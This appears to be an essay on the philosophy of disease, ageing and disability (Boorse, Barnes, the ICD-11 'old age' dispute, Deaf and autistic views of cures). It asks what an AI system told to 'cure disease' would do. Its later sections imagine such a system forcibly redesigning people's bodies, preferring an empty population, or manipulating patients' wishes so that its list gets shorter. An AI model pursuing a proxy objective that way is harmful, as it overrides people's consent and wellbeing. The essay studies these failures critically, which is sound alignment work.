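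No single philosophical dispute explains why the ten states divided every group. Menopause is typical for a woman's age, malnutrition has an outside cause, and some people may see addiction as a moral failing. Doctors were more willing than the public to call states diseases, but they disagreed among themselves just as much. Opinions on whether a state was a disease correlated closely (0.96) with opinions on whether taxes should pay for its treatment, though the correlation may be inflated because the two questions were next to each other on the form.

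A later analysis of the 20 states related to mental health, *Public, health professional and legislator perspectives on the concept of psychiatric disease* (Tikkinen, Rutanen and colleagues, 2019), found larger differences between groups. The share who called social anxiety disorder a disease was 45.5 percentage points higher among the 70 psychiatrists than among the 1,501 members of the public.

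Opinions also seem to change over time. In a 1970s survey in Britain and Canada, 67% of general practitioners and 22% of secondary school pupils considered depression a disease. In the Finnish survey, 94% of doctors other than psychiatrists and 75% of the public did, though some of the difference could be national. Still, an AI system that learned what "disease" meant from ordinary people in the 1970s might have left most depressed people untreated.

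Smaller studies of health workers support the same conclusion. Erueti, Glasziou and colleagues (2012), in *Do you think it's a disease?*, asked 183 medical students to classify 36 conditions, and 80% of them agreed that 16 were diseases. Hofmann (2017), in *Do health professionals have a prototype concept of disease?*, tested whether Norwegian health workers shared an idea of a typical disease, as people do of a typical bird, and concluded that they didn't.

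Other researchers study what influences these judgements by describing an invented condition and changing one detail at a time. The results conflict. *The Folk Concept of Disease* (2023) tentatively suggests that ordinary people are naturalists, because whether they disvalued a condition didn't seem to affect whether they called it a disease. But in an experiment described in *Normality and the Ordinary Concept of Disease*, people's judgements did depend on whether a condition was good or bad. They also depended on how common the condition was, although that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how normal it seemed to people. *They Had It Coming!* discusses evidence that people's judgements can also depend on a patient's moral character.

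According to *What is mental health and disorder?*, perceived dysfunction drives people's judgements about both mental health and disorder. Judgements about health also depend on how the condition turns out and how the person feels about it, while judgements about disorder also depend on where the condition came from. An AI system told to make people mentally healthy might therefore need to act differently from one told to cure mental disorders, even if the designers thought the two instructions meant the same thing.

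People seem to agree about many clear cases without sharing a rule that would settle the disputed ones. A system could learn the clear cases from people, but its answers in the disputed ones would depend on whom it had learned from, much as GPT-4's advice about the short 14-year-old changed with the role it was given.

### A list of bodily states

Ereshefsky meant his proposal for people discussing medical cases, but a designer could turn it into an instruction for an AI system. The designer would list particular bodily states, who wants each one changed, and why, instead of telling the system to "cure disease". The system would change only those states, only in the people who want them changed, and for the reasons given.

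| Bodily state | Who wants it changed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria parasites in the blood | Nearly everyone who has them | They cause fever and can kill |
| A knee ligament that gives way on steep ground | The climber | She wants to climb mountains |
| Inability to hear speech | Some deaf people but not others | Those who want a change want to hear other people talk |

The vegetarian's beef allergy isn't on the list because she doesn't mind it. The system would have no average to manipulate, since the number of parasites in one person's blood doesn't depend on anyone else's. It would also have a stopping point. It could use the third column to check its work, because a new ligament would be a failure if the climber still couldn't climb mountains.

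The list would also make some bad diagnoses easier to recognise. Cartwright called running away from slavery a disease. In a list like this, he would have had to write that slaveholders wanted the condition changed because they were losing labour. Slaveholders could still have approved the entry, so the designer would need a rule about whose wishes count. Counting only the wishes of the person with the condition would protect the runaway, but it would let Typhoid Mary refuse treatment while she went on infecting people. Separating facts from values doesn't answer Lalumera's question about who is entitled to set an aim.

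A designer couldn't fill in the list from a survey about disease either. In Finland, more than 80% of every group surveyed called autism a disease, but supporters of the neurodiversity movement regard it as a legitimate way of being different. More than 80% said wrinkles weren't a disease, yet many people pay doctors to remove them. The designer would instead have to ask people what they want changed. The designer would also have to protect their answers from the system, which could otherwise shorten its list by persuading the climber that she no longer cared about mountains.

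### Conditions nobody has listed

The main drawback of the list is that the system would ignore any condition missing from it. In the summer of 2019, nobody could have listed infection with the virus that causes COVID-19. The first patients' lungs were failing and they were plainly suffering, so almost any theory of disease would have given a system reason to treat them, but a system limited to a list would have had no reason to do so until somebody added an entry.

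Rare conditions would cause a similar problem, since a designer could easily overlook them. Babies and people in comas can't say what they want changed, so someone would have to speak for them. People also can't ask for help with a tumour they don't know about, although a general entry for tumours on the list would cover it. If a malaria treatment unexpectedly damaged the patient's nerves, that damage wouldn't be on the list either. Russell's warning about objectives that leave something out applies to long lists as well as short ones.

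A designer could lengthen the list by copying an official classification such as the ICD. The list would then cover thousands of conditions, but it would also reintroduce the judgements of the committees that wrote the classification, with no record of who wanted each condition changed.

A better system would use a broad definition of disease to notice problems and the list to decide which ones to act on. It could report any unlisted state that might be a disease under Boorse's, Wakefield's or Nordenfelt's theory, and people would decide whether to add it to the list. The theories' disagreements matter much less when the result is a report than when it is an operation. A needless report about a cherry angioma would waste a few minutes of someone's time, though so many states are pathological under Boorse's theory that the system would have to prioritize serious and fast-spreading conditions.

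If a new virus appeared, the system would report a cluster of patients with failing lungs, and people could add the infection to the list within days. Some patients might die before it was added. The designer could reduce that risk by letting the system treat anyone who asked for help, as Hesslow's mechanic would, even if their condition was not on the list.

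## Ageing and disability: where the theories give opposite instructions

Disagreement between the theories would be tolerable in a system that only reported possible diseases, but not in one that acted on a theory. Suppose an 80-year-old man's leg muscles have weakened about as much as most men's do by that age. He can no longer climb the stairs to his flat, and he hates it. The woman next door was born deaf, uses sign language and has no wish to hear. On Boorse's theory she has a disease and he doesn't. On Nordenfelt's it is probably the other way round, because weak legs keep him from something he needs to be even minimally happy, while she can reach all her vital goals without hearing. Depending on its theory, an AI system told to cure disease would treat one and ignore the other, and it would make the same choice for millions of people like them.

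### Decline that is typical for one's age

Boorse compares people with others of their own age because bodies do different things at different stages of life. For example, skeletons stop growing by adulthood. Without age groups, every baby would count as diseased for being unable to walk. By the same rule, if muscles typically weaken by 80, Boorse doesn't count that weakness as a disease when it comes from inside the body.

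He admitted in 1977 that some medical sources disagree and list the progressive failures of normal ageing as diseases. He was puzzled that doctors don't always treat old age as a stage with its own norms, as they do childhood, especially since some of the same limitations are normal in children. He left ageing as an anomaly that deserved more work. He thought that if nobody resolved it or found a better theory, people could reasonably conclude that ageing doesn't fit the traditional concept of disease.

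Boorse's theory still counts much of what goes wrong in old people as disease. It requires every part of the body to work in every place where it typically works. Nearly everyone has fatty deposits in their arteries, but not all in the same spots, so a deposit where most people's arteries are clear is still a disease. Only evenly spread decline, such as a general thickening of the artery walls after a certain age, doesn't count. A system following Boorse might therefore clear a blockage from an old man's artery and leave the thickened wall around it alone.

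The alternative is to judge all adults by the standard of young ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leg strength averages 100 at age 25 and 70 at age 80, with a standard deviation of 15 at both ages, and that anyone more than two standard deviations below average counts as diseased. Then 2.3% of 80-year-olds are diseased if they are compared with each other, and half are if they are compared with 25-year-olds.

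Boorse considered this change in response to the osteoporosis problem. It would make menopause a disease, so a system might try to restart ovulation in 60-year-old women who are glad it has stopped. In *Disability, Health, and Normal Function*, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes notes, and Boorse concedes, that the theory could also no longer separate normal ageing, such as grey hair, from age-related pathology, such as arthritis. Keeping the narrow age groups causes a problem too. Doctors have diagnosed osteoarthritis in almost half of Americans over 65, and Barnes doubts that a condition so common in an age group can count as atypical of it.

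### Old age on the other theories

Leg muscles were selected for moving the body, and that function is not defined relative to age. On a selected-effect theory, muscles too weak to climb a flight of stairs therefore seem to be failing, even in old age. Caplan (2017), in *How can aging be thought of as anything other than a disease?*, reaches a similar conclusion on biological grounds. He contrasts ageing with growth and sexual maturation, and calls the changes it brings "manifestly dysfunctional" because they result from cell functions collapsing or deteriorating.

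Evolutionary biology makes this less certain. Feltes (2026), in *Aging is not a disease*, describes three classic explanations of why organisms age:

- Natural selection weakens with age, so mutations that do harm only late in life accumulate.
- Genes that help the young to reproduce can spread even if they damage the old.
- Bodies divide limited energy between reproduction and repair, so repair falls short.

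All three imply that selection did little to keep 80-year-old legs strong, though none makes decline itself a function. A selected-effect theorist therefore has to decide whether the muscles are for moving the body at any age, or only at ages when selection was strong. Hundertmark's Blueprint View could support either answer. A tendency to weaken at 80 would hardly have prevented the muscles from being selected, so the old man might already be in his design state, whether or not he can climb stairs.

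Normativists have no single answer either. Everybody ages, so on Cooper's theory the old man isn't unlucky, at least until most other people have had a treatment that he hasn't. Schramme considers reasons why ageing might be good for people and concludes that nobody can justify a general verdict on it. A system using a normativist theory would then have to ask about particular changes in particular people. For example, someone could reasonably want new knees but be happy to have lost the ambition they had at 30.

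On a hybrid theory, the system would treat the declines that are both dysfunctional and harmful. *The aging-disease false dichotomy* offers a borderline case. Freckles come from sun damage to pigment cells but are not an illness, and wrinkles may be similar. A system using Wakefield's theory would strengthen the old man's legs, if their weakness is a dysfunction, but leave his wrinkles untreated. However, wrinkles might also count as harmful in a society that despised people for looking old.

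### The dispute over "old age" in the ICD-11

The tenth edition of the ICD, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, had a code for "senility", a word that had become insulting. For the eleventh edition, the organisation proposed to call it "old age" instead, under the code MG2A (Rabheru, Byles and Kalache, 2022, *How “old age” was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11*). This code was in the section for symptoms and signs not classified elsewhere. A second code, XT9T, marked a condition as "ageing-related", which the draft defined as caused by "pathological processes which persistently lead to the loss of organism's adaptation". *Debate Rages on the Inclusion of Old Age in the ICD-11* credits both codes to the work of Daria Khaltourina of the International Longevity Alliance, a group that wants medicine to treat ageing.

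Gerontologists in Brazil objected when the Portuguese translation of ICD-11 came out, according to the University of Oxford's *ICD-11 and an argument about “old age”*, and a public campaign followed under the slogan "Old Age is Not a Disease". The Latin American Academy of Medicine for Older Persons complained in *Old age and the new ICD-11* that the WHO was promoting "healthy ageing" while listing old age among morbid conditions. Rabheru and colleagues, who took part in the campaign, had the more practical worry that a doctor who can write down "old age" may stop looking for the treatable cause of a patient's problem.

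Longevity researchers defended the codes. Longevity for All lists two letters to a Lancet journal, both titled "Advanced pathological ageing should be represented in the ICD". The Harvard biologist David Sinclair signed one of them.

The campaigners met the ICD-11 committee in October 2021 and suggested three replacements: "senescence", "frailty" and "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity". Intrinsic capacity means all the physical and mental capacities that a person can draw on. The organisation adopted the third as the new title of MG2A and changed "pathological" to "biological" in the definition of XT9T. Rabheru and colleagues add that it had never meant to call ageing a disease. Both sides could claim to have won. In *Aging is a medical target in ICD-11 with 2 codes*, the International Longevity Alliance celebrates the inclusion of ageing as a treatable condition. The 2026 release,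 reproduced in Find-A-Code's *MG2A Ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity* (2026), lists "old age" only as a deprecated synonym but still lists "ageing" as an ordinary one.

The campaigners feared that the label would lead doctors to do less for old people. The same label would give an AI system told to cure every disease a reason to do more, even to people who didn't want treatment. If the system took its list of tasks from the ICD-11, the change from "pathological" to "biological" might remove ageing from the list, even though nobody's body had changed.

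### Ageing as a disease in 2025 and 2026

Feltes makes the fullest recent case against calling ageing a disease. He argues that high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes have diagnostic thresholds and affect only some people, whereas ageing has no threshold or clear onset and affects everyone. He also cites a comparison of 46 species, which found that in some the risk of death stays level or falls with age. If ageing were like a disease, he says, we would expect it to follow a consistent pattern across species.

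Some of Feltes's argument is weak. A condition can be a disease in humans regardless of what happens to tortoises, and tooth decay is a disease even though nearly everyone gets it. He also relies on Boorse's definition, which already implies that typical ageing is normal, so the biology adds little. His point about thresholds matters more to a designer, because a system can't treat ageing without a rule for how much decline is too much.

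The longevity researcher Alan Cohen, quoted by the science journalist Ian Taylor in *We may have finally found the real cause of ageing* (2026), suggests that ageing may be "thousands of processes that are independently happening". If so, "cure ageing" is as vague an instruction as "cure disease", and a designer would do better to name particular changes to treat.

Other researchers do call ageing a disease. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* describes SENS, a research programme that treats ageing as a pathological process and the main driver of cancer, heart disease and dementia. SENS also defines health strictly as the absence of disease, so a system that shared its assumptions would classify very few people of advanced age as healthy. *Aging as disease* defends the label on philosophical grounds and finds that none of three common objections defeats it. *Is Aging a Disease?* (Mendoza-Núñez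 and Mendoza-Soto, 2024) instead regards the proposal as an example of prejudice against old people. *Intensive care of the very old* values the anti-ageing and longevity markets at between $20 billion and $60 billion each in 2024, and warns that financial interests influence which conditions are classed as diseases.

*Inflammaging Beyond Biomarkers* reports that neither the FDA nor its European counterpart classifies ageing as a disease, so researchers test treatments for it indirectly, on illnesses that come with age. TAME, a proposed trial of the cheap diabetes drug metformin, is the best-known attempt to get round this. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* reports that the trial's advocates and the FDA agreed to measure success by whether people stay free of several common late-life illnesses. They therefore didn't have to decide whether ageing is a disease. As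 of September 2026, the trial had not begun, because nobody had provided the roughly $50 million it would cost.

That agreement suggests that whether ageing is labelled a disease may matter less for an AI system than the dispute implies. According to *From wellness to medicine*, many geroscience researchers think ageing drives many chronic diseases and that slowing it would delay them together. If they are right, a system instructed to *prevent* disease would have a strong reason to slow ageing even on Boorse's age-relative theory. The label would determine what the system should do only if the system were limited to curing existing diseases, or if a decline led to no further illness, as may be true of the old man's weak legs.

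### Barnes on disability and normal function

The difficulty is reversed for the deaf neighbour, because Boorse's theory makes her a patient even though she has no complaint. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes argues that being physically disabled makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off. She accepts that disabled people miss out on some good things and that a particular person may be worse off for being disabled. Deaf people can't enjoy birdsong, but they may have goods that hearing people lack, and much of what is hard about their lives comes from a society arranged for people who hear. Her opponents think disability would tend to make lives worse even if society treated disabled people perfectly.

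Barnes separately criticises theories that define pathology by normal function. She accepts that most physical disabilities involve some pathology and considers access to medical care especially important for disabled people, but argues that these theories can't explain why. For Boorse, a pathological state reduces the ability to survive or reproduce. Deafness doesn't in itself shorten anyone's life or make them infertile. Boorse also can't appeal to ancestors who needed to hear predators, because he measures function by what a body part contributes now. So it is unclear which ability the neighbour is supposed to have lost.

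Boorse answered part of this in 1977. He argued that functions belong to parts of the body, and ears in general help people survive, so an ear that doesn't hear has failed even if its owner lives to 100. He even doubted that every disease must make people slightly less likely to leave descendants. On this view deafness counts as a disease, but that doesn't fully answer Barnes. If hearing made no difference to anyone's survival in a modern city, "ears help people survive" would be true only in other surroundings, and someone would have to say which surroundings count.

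Barnes also rejects repairs that rely on benchmark environments, as Hausman's does, or on natural selection. Cohen, in *Introduction to Part I* of the same volume, sums up her deeper point: disabled people can function well without functioning normally. He also describes a harsher criticism by Ani Satz, who says that health care favours typical ways of doing things, such as walking over using a wheelchair, often without regard to which works better. She calls this a form of eugenics. That is a severe word for a hospital's funding policy, but it would fit better if an AI system edited deafness out of every embryo, which would end Deaf communities within a lifetime without treating any deaf adults.

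### Deaf and autistic objections to a cure

A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the ear and stimulates the hearing nerve. In 1990 the FDA approved implants for children as young as two, and the following year the National Association of the Deaf, an American organisation run by deaf people, condemned the decision. Many people who write "Deaf" with a capital letter see themselves as a linguistic minority with its own history and culture. They objected to surgery on healthy children too young to have a say. The device doesn't give a child normal hearing, and professionals often advised parents against signing, so a child could grow up fluent in neither speech nor sign. Some also feared that their communities would die out.

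Defenders of implants reply that waiting is also a decision, because children learn spoken language far more easily in their first few years. They add that more than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, who usually don't sign when the child is born, and that a child has no duty to join a community. These are good replies, but they don't justify keeping a child from sign language, since a child with an implant can still learn it. The association softened its position somewhat in 2000, when it accepted implants as one option among several.

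Deaf people also disagree with each other. Many adults have chosen implants for themselves, and someone who goes deaf at 50, with a job and a marriage that depend on speech, usually wants to hear again. This person and the neighbour could have identical hearing test results.

Autistic objections to a cure go further, because they concern who the person is. In *Don't Mourn for Us* (1993), the autistic activist Jim Sinclair told parents that autism affects every experience and thought a person has. Sinclair argued that there is no normal child hidden behind the autism, so parents who wish for a cure are wishing for a different child. If Sinclair is right, a system that "cured" autistic adults against their will would be redesigning them almost completely.

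But some autistic people do want a cure. The writer Jonathan Mitchell has said for years that he wants one, and he blames autism for much that he has missed in life. Parents of autistic people who can't speak, or who injure themselves, often say that the activists' experience is nothing like their children's. In 2021 a *Lancet* commission proposed the term "profound autism" for people who need constant care and have little language or a severe intellectual disability. People with profound autism can seldom take part in this argument. Activists answer that an autistic person who can speak still knows more about being autistic than a parent who isn't autistic. Even if that's true, autistic people who can speak may not want the same things as those with profound autism.

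Some of the conflict disappears if the system has a narrower target. Many autistic people have epilepsy, anxiety or bad insomnia and would like to be rid of it, whatever they think about autism. A system could treat the seizures without trying to change anything else about the person, provided its instructions listed seizures rather than autism.

### Whose verdict?

The theories differ over who or what has the last word:

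| Theory | What has the last word | The old man's legs | The neighbour's deafness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boorse, with narrow age groups | Biology | Not a disease | Disease |
| Boorse, with young adults as the standard | Biology | Disease | Disease |
| Nordenfelt | The person's vital goals | Disease | Not a disease |
| Engelhardt | Society | Disputed | Probably a disease |
| Wakefield | Biology and society together | Disease if the weakness is a dysfunction | Disease if her culture judges it harmful |

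Wakefield's answer about the neighbour is harder to apply than it looks because she belongs to both a Deaf culture and a mostly hearing country, and the two may judge deafness differently.

The case for biology is that it doesn't depend on fashion or prejudice. It can reveal a tumour nobody has noticed, and it applies equally to babies and to people who can't communicate. But the table lists both answers for the old man under biology, depending on which age group someone chose to compare him with. And even where biologists agree, as they do that the neighbour's ears don't work, they haven't shown that she would be better off if she could hear.

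Society has a claim because other people pay for treatment and live with the results. They may also notice when someone has become used to bad conditions. But most of them have never been deaf. Cohen describes Daniel Goldberg's work on "testimonial" injustice, in which prejudice makes listeners give a speaker less credit than they should. If a hearing majority dismisses the neighbour's contentment as making the best of things, nothing she says can count as evidence against that view.

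But she knows what her life is like and would have to live with any change to it. One objection is that she has never heard anything, so she can't know what she is missing. This is true, but hearing people know equally little about growing up with sign language, and it would be unfair to discount her judgement for inexperience and not theirs. Barnes has also argued that people who explain away disabled people's satisfaction as an adaptive preference often assume what they need to prove, that disability is bad. The objection is stronger when there is separate evidence of harm, as with the woman whose society never let girls go to school.

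Part of this disagreement is factual, since the outsiders' verdict would have more support if disabled people's lives went about as badly as outsiders imagine. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54% of those with serious and persistent disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Some may have rated a poor life as good because they had lowered their standards. Riis and colleagues (2005) partly avoided this problem by asking kidney patients on dialysis about their mood at random moments over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy than healthy people, although healthy people had expected them to be.

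Lucas (2007), however, used large German and British surveys that followed the same people for years, and found that those who became disabled had a moderate to large fall in life satisfaction and recovered little of it. Both results can be true, because outsiders can exaggerate a real loss. Lucas's subjects had also lost abilities they had relied on, which makes them more like the person who goes deaf at 50 than like the neighbour. The surveys also couldn't easily separate the effect of an impairment from that of lost income or a workplace with no lift.

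Better studies could test Barnes's view of deafness. If she is right, the gap in wellbeing between deaf and hearing people should shrink or vanish in places where schools, employers and doctors use sign language. If the gap stayed large there, that would count against her view. Researchers could also ask people who have experienced both deafness and hearing, including adults who received implants and later stopped using them, to compare the two.

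On present evidence, a system would do best to follow an adult's wishes about their own body whenever they can express them. It could use biology to find the people worth asking. Surveys wouldn't settle what to do for a deaf baby, because averages don't show which life that child would come to prefer, and someone else has to choose before the child can. The old man is an easier case than the long argument about ageing suggests. He remembers what his legs could do at 25, so he can compare being young with being old better than almost anyone who might overrule him.

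## Whether any theory of disease rules out an unwanted redesign

None of the main theories of disease would by itself ensure that a machine told to cure disease left people recognisably as they were, and the reason is much the same for all of them. A system that followed people's wishes about their own bodies wouldn't redesign anyone who objected, but that protection would come from their wishes rather than from the system's theory of disease.

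### Bodies with nothing wrong with them

A theory of disease classifies bodily states as pathological or not. Let P(b) be the number of pathological conditions in a body b under the designer's chosen theory. If the goal is to minimise disease, all bodies with P(b) = 0 are equally optimal. These include an ordinary, perfectly healthy body, if one exists, and any body that could be built in which nothing counts as pathological.

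An AI system treating a woman with mild asthma and a bad knee could clear her airways and mend the knee. Or it could give her a body with stronger lungs, unbreakable bones, grey skin and a different face, in which every organ works at least as well as organs normally do. If she would have refused this second body, it is an unwanted redesign. But P(b) could be zero for both bodies, so the goal gives the system no reason to choose the repaired one.

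A system that minimised disease only at one moment would have no reason to rebuild her rather than mend her body. But her mended body will fall ill again. If, to use invented numbers, she would develop 40 more conditions over her lifetime in the ordinary body and none in the rebuilt one, a system that minimised disease over her whole life would prefer to rebuild her.

Boorse's distinction between a disease and something that can lead to one explains the preference. Having an appendix isn't a disease, but it makes appendicitis possible, so an appendix is unhealthy only in the sense that smoking is. A system that treated existing diseases would leave a normal appendix alone, but one that minimised future disease would have a reason to remove it.

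Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) gives the general warning that a system whose objective depends on only k of n variables will often set the others to extreme values. Here the variables are features of a body, and a theory of disease covers only some of them. It mostly leaves out skin colour and the shape of a face. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that the pattern is likely when the objective pushes its own variables to unusual values, and less so when they need only reach plausible ones. The risk is therefore lower for mending a knee, which takes only ordinary values, than for a lifetime without any disease, which probably no human body has ever achieved.

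Two recent theorems bear on how much a short definition can protect people. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy for what people want will cause catastrophe unless the proxy is specified with an astronomical number of bits. Boorse's definition takes only a paragraph. It refers to a vast number of facts about human bodies, but those facts describe how bodies work, not what people want from them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy. But the proof uses an unnatural proxy, and the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce anything like it. Together, the theorems make an unwanted redesign a real possibility but don't give its probability.

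Part of the difficulty is that "unwanted" describes a person's attitude to a body rather than the body itself. Suppose identical twins receive identical new bodies, which one requested and the other refused. On a naturalist theory, P(b) must be the same for both because their bodies are the same. The wrong done to the second twin depends on her wishes, which have no effect on P(b).

### A world without patients

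The system would score a population by adding up P(b) for everyone in it, so an empty population would score zero.

Moral philosophers have argued about a similar result since the 1950s. Karl Popper had proposed that people should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, Smart (1958) replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Popper's principle implies that the ruler ought to use it, because everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying. Smart admits that Popper's two other principles, against intolerance and tyranny, might condemn the ruler, but they would have to override the principle about suffering to do so.

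Boorse's broad use of "disease" offers a little protection. He includes injuries and causes of death, such as drowning and electrocution, because otherwise a person could be "perfectly healthy and dead". Killing the woman with the bad knee would therefore add one fatal condition to the total, but it would also prevent the 40 conditions she was going to develop. A system that stopped people from having children wouldn't add any conditions.

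One correction is to count healthy people instead of diseases, which gives an empty world the worst possible score. But a system that maximised the number of healthy people could replace the present population with a larger and healthier one. Knutsson (2019) shows the same problem in the debate about happiness, where a theory that adds up good lives can approve of killing everyone if slightly happier beings take their place. If a designer added that everyone now alive must stay alive, the system could still change their bodies in any way that left P(b) at zero.

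### Fixing the standard to present humans

Permanently fixing Boorse's reference class to people alive today would stop the system from changing the average. If the system removed everybody's sense of smell, everybody would have a disease, even many generations later.

That is valuable, but it sets only a minimum level of function and no upper limit. Boorse's 2024 paper still defines the pathological as statistically subnormal function, so every upgrade is consistent with health.

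In 1977 Boorse considered the idea of "positive health", meaning something better than the absence of disease. In its broadest version, any gain in function makes a person healthier, even if no human has had that function before. The Bionic Woman, a television character whose implants gave her extraordinary strength and hearing, would then be healthier than anyone else. Boorse objected that there is no single direction of improvement above the norm, since training for strength can reduce speed, and nobody can become both the best boxer and the best pianist that their inheritance allows. Treatments for disease all move people towards the same norm, but improvements beyond it diverge, and choosing between them requires value judgements, which Boorse's theory deliberately excludes.

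The system could also change people without making any function better or worse. Boorse notes that human blood is typically A, B, AB or O, and that human eyes are typically blue, brown or green. Health doesn't require any particular one of these, so giving everyone the same blood group and eye color wouldn't make anybody diseased. Uniformity might even reduce disease. Boorse mentions some evidence that blood groups carry different risks of stomach cancer and diabetes, and he has no doubt that body build affects the risk of heart disease. Many people would object to being given the same build as everyone else, though few would mind losing their blood group.

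### Counting any departure from normal

If a minimum level of function isn't enough, a designer could also set a maximum, so that unusually good function counts as disease too. This would block most upgrades. For example, unbreakable bones would be as pathological as brittle ones.

Boorse considered and rejected a standard of this kind, which would define disease by abnormal structure instead of poor function. He objected that superior function involves abnormal structure as often as inferior function does. Under that definition, an athlete's exceptional heart would be pathological, and a system told to cure disease would have to weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar question about whether engineers should design powered wheelchairs to stop at the distance where a walking person would tire, so that the chairs don't "enhance" their users.

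Nearly everyone, not only athletes, would count as a patient if normal meant within two standard deviations of the average in either direction. On any one trait that follows a bell curve, about 4.6% of people fall outside that range. Across 100 unrelated traits, about 99% of people would fall outside it at least once. With only a lower limit, the figure is still 90%, but the system would then only raise people's abilities. Boorse remarks that perhaps no individual frog is a perfect specimen of its species, because every frog is unusual in some way. A system with the two-sided goal would prevent one redesign but cause another by pushing nearly everyone towards the average.

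Capping treatment at normal function also fails to protect people who don't want to be normal. If a woman born deaf doesn't want ordinary hearing, the standard still requires it, and giving it to her by force would be an unwanted redesign towards the average.

The designer could exempt the athlete by applying the ceiling only to changes the system makes. That seems more sensible, but it would be a rule about what the system may do rather than a theory of disease.

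### Restoring an earlier body

A more modest idea is that curing people means giving them back the body they had before they fell ill. Hofmann (2017), in *Limits to human enhancement*, takes up a classification by Coenen and colleagues that separates three kinds of intervention:

- restoring people or preventing illness, for which they use the Latin phrase *restitutio ad integrum*;
- therapeutic enhancement, which leaves patients better off than before their illness or accident;
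- non-therapeutic enhancement, which improves natural abilities or creates new ones.

A system limited to restoration would have to compare the woman with the bad knee to her own past, a comparison that no reference class requires. Her earlier body didn't have grey skin or unbreakable bones, so the system couldn't give her either. Of the ways to amend the goal, limiting it to restoration best matches what most people with an injury want.

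Restoration fails for conditions that people have had since birth. A baby with phenylketonuria lacks an enzyme and, without treatment, will suffer brain damage. The baby has no earlier, healthy state for a doctor to restore. Boorse notes a related problem with defining health as fulfilling one's own potential, since a person born blind could do so and still be blind. Restoration is awkward for later illnesses too. The day before a heart attack, the patient's arteries were already clogged, and a child who recovers from two years of leukaemia shouldn't return to the body they had before the illness.

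The natural fix is to restore what the person would have had if nothing had gone wrong. This covers the baby, but it needs a theory of what counts as going wrong. Hundertmark's Blueprint View supplies one, because its standard is what someone could do if all their faulty parts worked. But its definition of complete health requires a person to have "at least" those abilities, so extra abilities don't make anyone less healthy.

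The Blueprint View also compares abilities rather than body parts. Hundertmark accepts that people can recover an ability without repairing the part that failed, as when blind people learn to find their way by hearing. By the same reasoning, an AI system could replace every organ in someone's body, as long as the new body could do everything the old one should have done. Hundertmark would call any further gain an enhancement. A system told only to treat people would therefore have no reason to make them stronger than their design state, but its treatment could still give them grey skin and a new face.

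### Counting the unwanted change itself

If the woman hates her new body, perhaps her hatred of it should count as a disease. The redesign would then create a pathological condition, and P(b) would no longer be zero.

Boorse can't accept this, because he denies that a condition becomes pathological when a patient or a society wants it changed. He points out that medical texts don't list unwanted pregnancy as a disease. Wakefield can't accept it either, at least while the new body works as it should, because he requires a dysfunction as well as harm. Her misery would be like grief. It might develop into a depressive disorder, but that would give the system a reason to treat the depression, not a reason to restore her old body.

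Some normativists can count the change as a disease. It fits Cooper's three conditions well: the new body is bad for the woman, she is unlucky because the system could easily have left her alone, and medicine might be able to reverse it. Under Nordenfelt's theory, the change is a disease only if she can no longer be even minimally happy, so she counts as healthy if she resents the new body but gets on with her life.

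A theory on which rejecting one's body is enough to make it diseased protects people from an unwanted redesign, but it also counts people who dislike their ordinary noses as diseased. The system would then have millions of new patients. A normativist can avoid this by requiring something worse than dislike, but then a redesign that people merely disliked wouldn't count as disease either.

The protection may not work. In the invented example, rebuilding the woman prevents 40 conditions and creates one, so a system that only counted diseases would go ahead. To stop it, the designer would have to give her rejection more weight than the 40 conditions together, and the definition of disease does not supply that weight. If her rejection always outweighed the prevented conditions, the rule would amount to a ban on changing people without their agreement. The system could also remove the new disease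 by changing her attitude, as with the climber who loved mountains.

Future generations are harder still to protect. Hofmann describes an argument about a dietary supplement that would prevent dyslexia in a child if the mother took it while pregnant. Withholding it would make the child worse off. According to this argument, failing to enhance an embryo's mind wouldn't make the child worse off, because the enhanced embryo would have become a different child. Whether enhancement changes who is born is open to dispute. If it does, a redesigned embryo also becomes a different person, who has no earlier body to miss and wouldn't otherwise have existed. A system could then respect the wishes of every living adult while redesigning all their children, and a definition that depends on someone being made worse off wouldn't rule this out.

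### Hofmann's search for a limit

Hofmann's 2017 review comes closest to directly testing the question, though he doesn't discuss AI. He assumes that human enhancement needs some limit and asks whether the ideas of nature, therapy or disease can provide one.

He thinks neither side has a decisive argument about nature. Evolution produces bad traits as well as good ones, and "natural" has too many meanings to settle much. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, found five meanings in public debate, ranging from the belief that nature knows best to disgust at new technology. Appeals to therapy are no more decisive, since ordinary medicine already includes non-therapeutic services such as contraception and cosmetic dentistry.

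On disease, he gives a separate verdict on each family of theories:

- **Normativist theories** are unsuitable, because anything can in principle become a disease.
- **Naturalist theories** offer the most resistance. Someone who thinks medicine should protect species-typical functioning doesn't have to accept the argument that enhancement is good because it improves welfare.
- **Hybrid theories** gain little from their harm condition. Where only intelligence brings rewards, it may be harmful not to be very intelligent.

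Even the naturalist limit doesn't settle whether to intervene. Hofmann cites a thinner ozone layer, which would leave white people more vulnerable to skin cancer even though their skin worked as it typically does. A strict naturalist would see no disease to treat until the cancers appeared, and many people would think that a poor reason not to help.

Hofmann seems too hard on hybrid theories. On Wakefield's theory, an average mind that works normally isn't disordered, however much it disadvantages the person. But limiting which conditions the system treats wouldn't stop it from redesigning the woman with the bad knee, because her asthma is a disease on any of these theories and the system rebuilds her to cure it.

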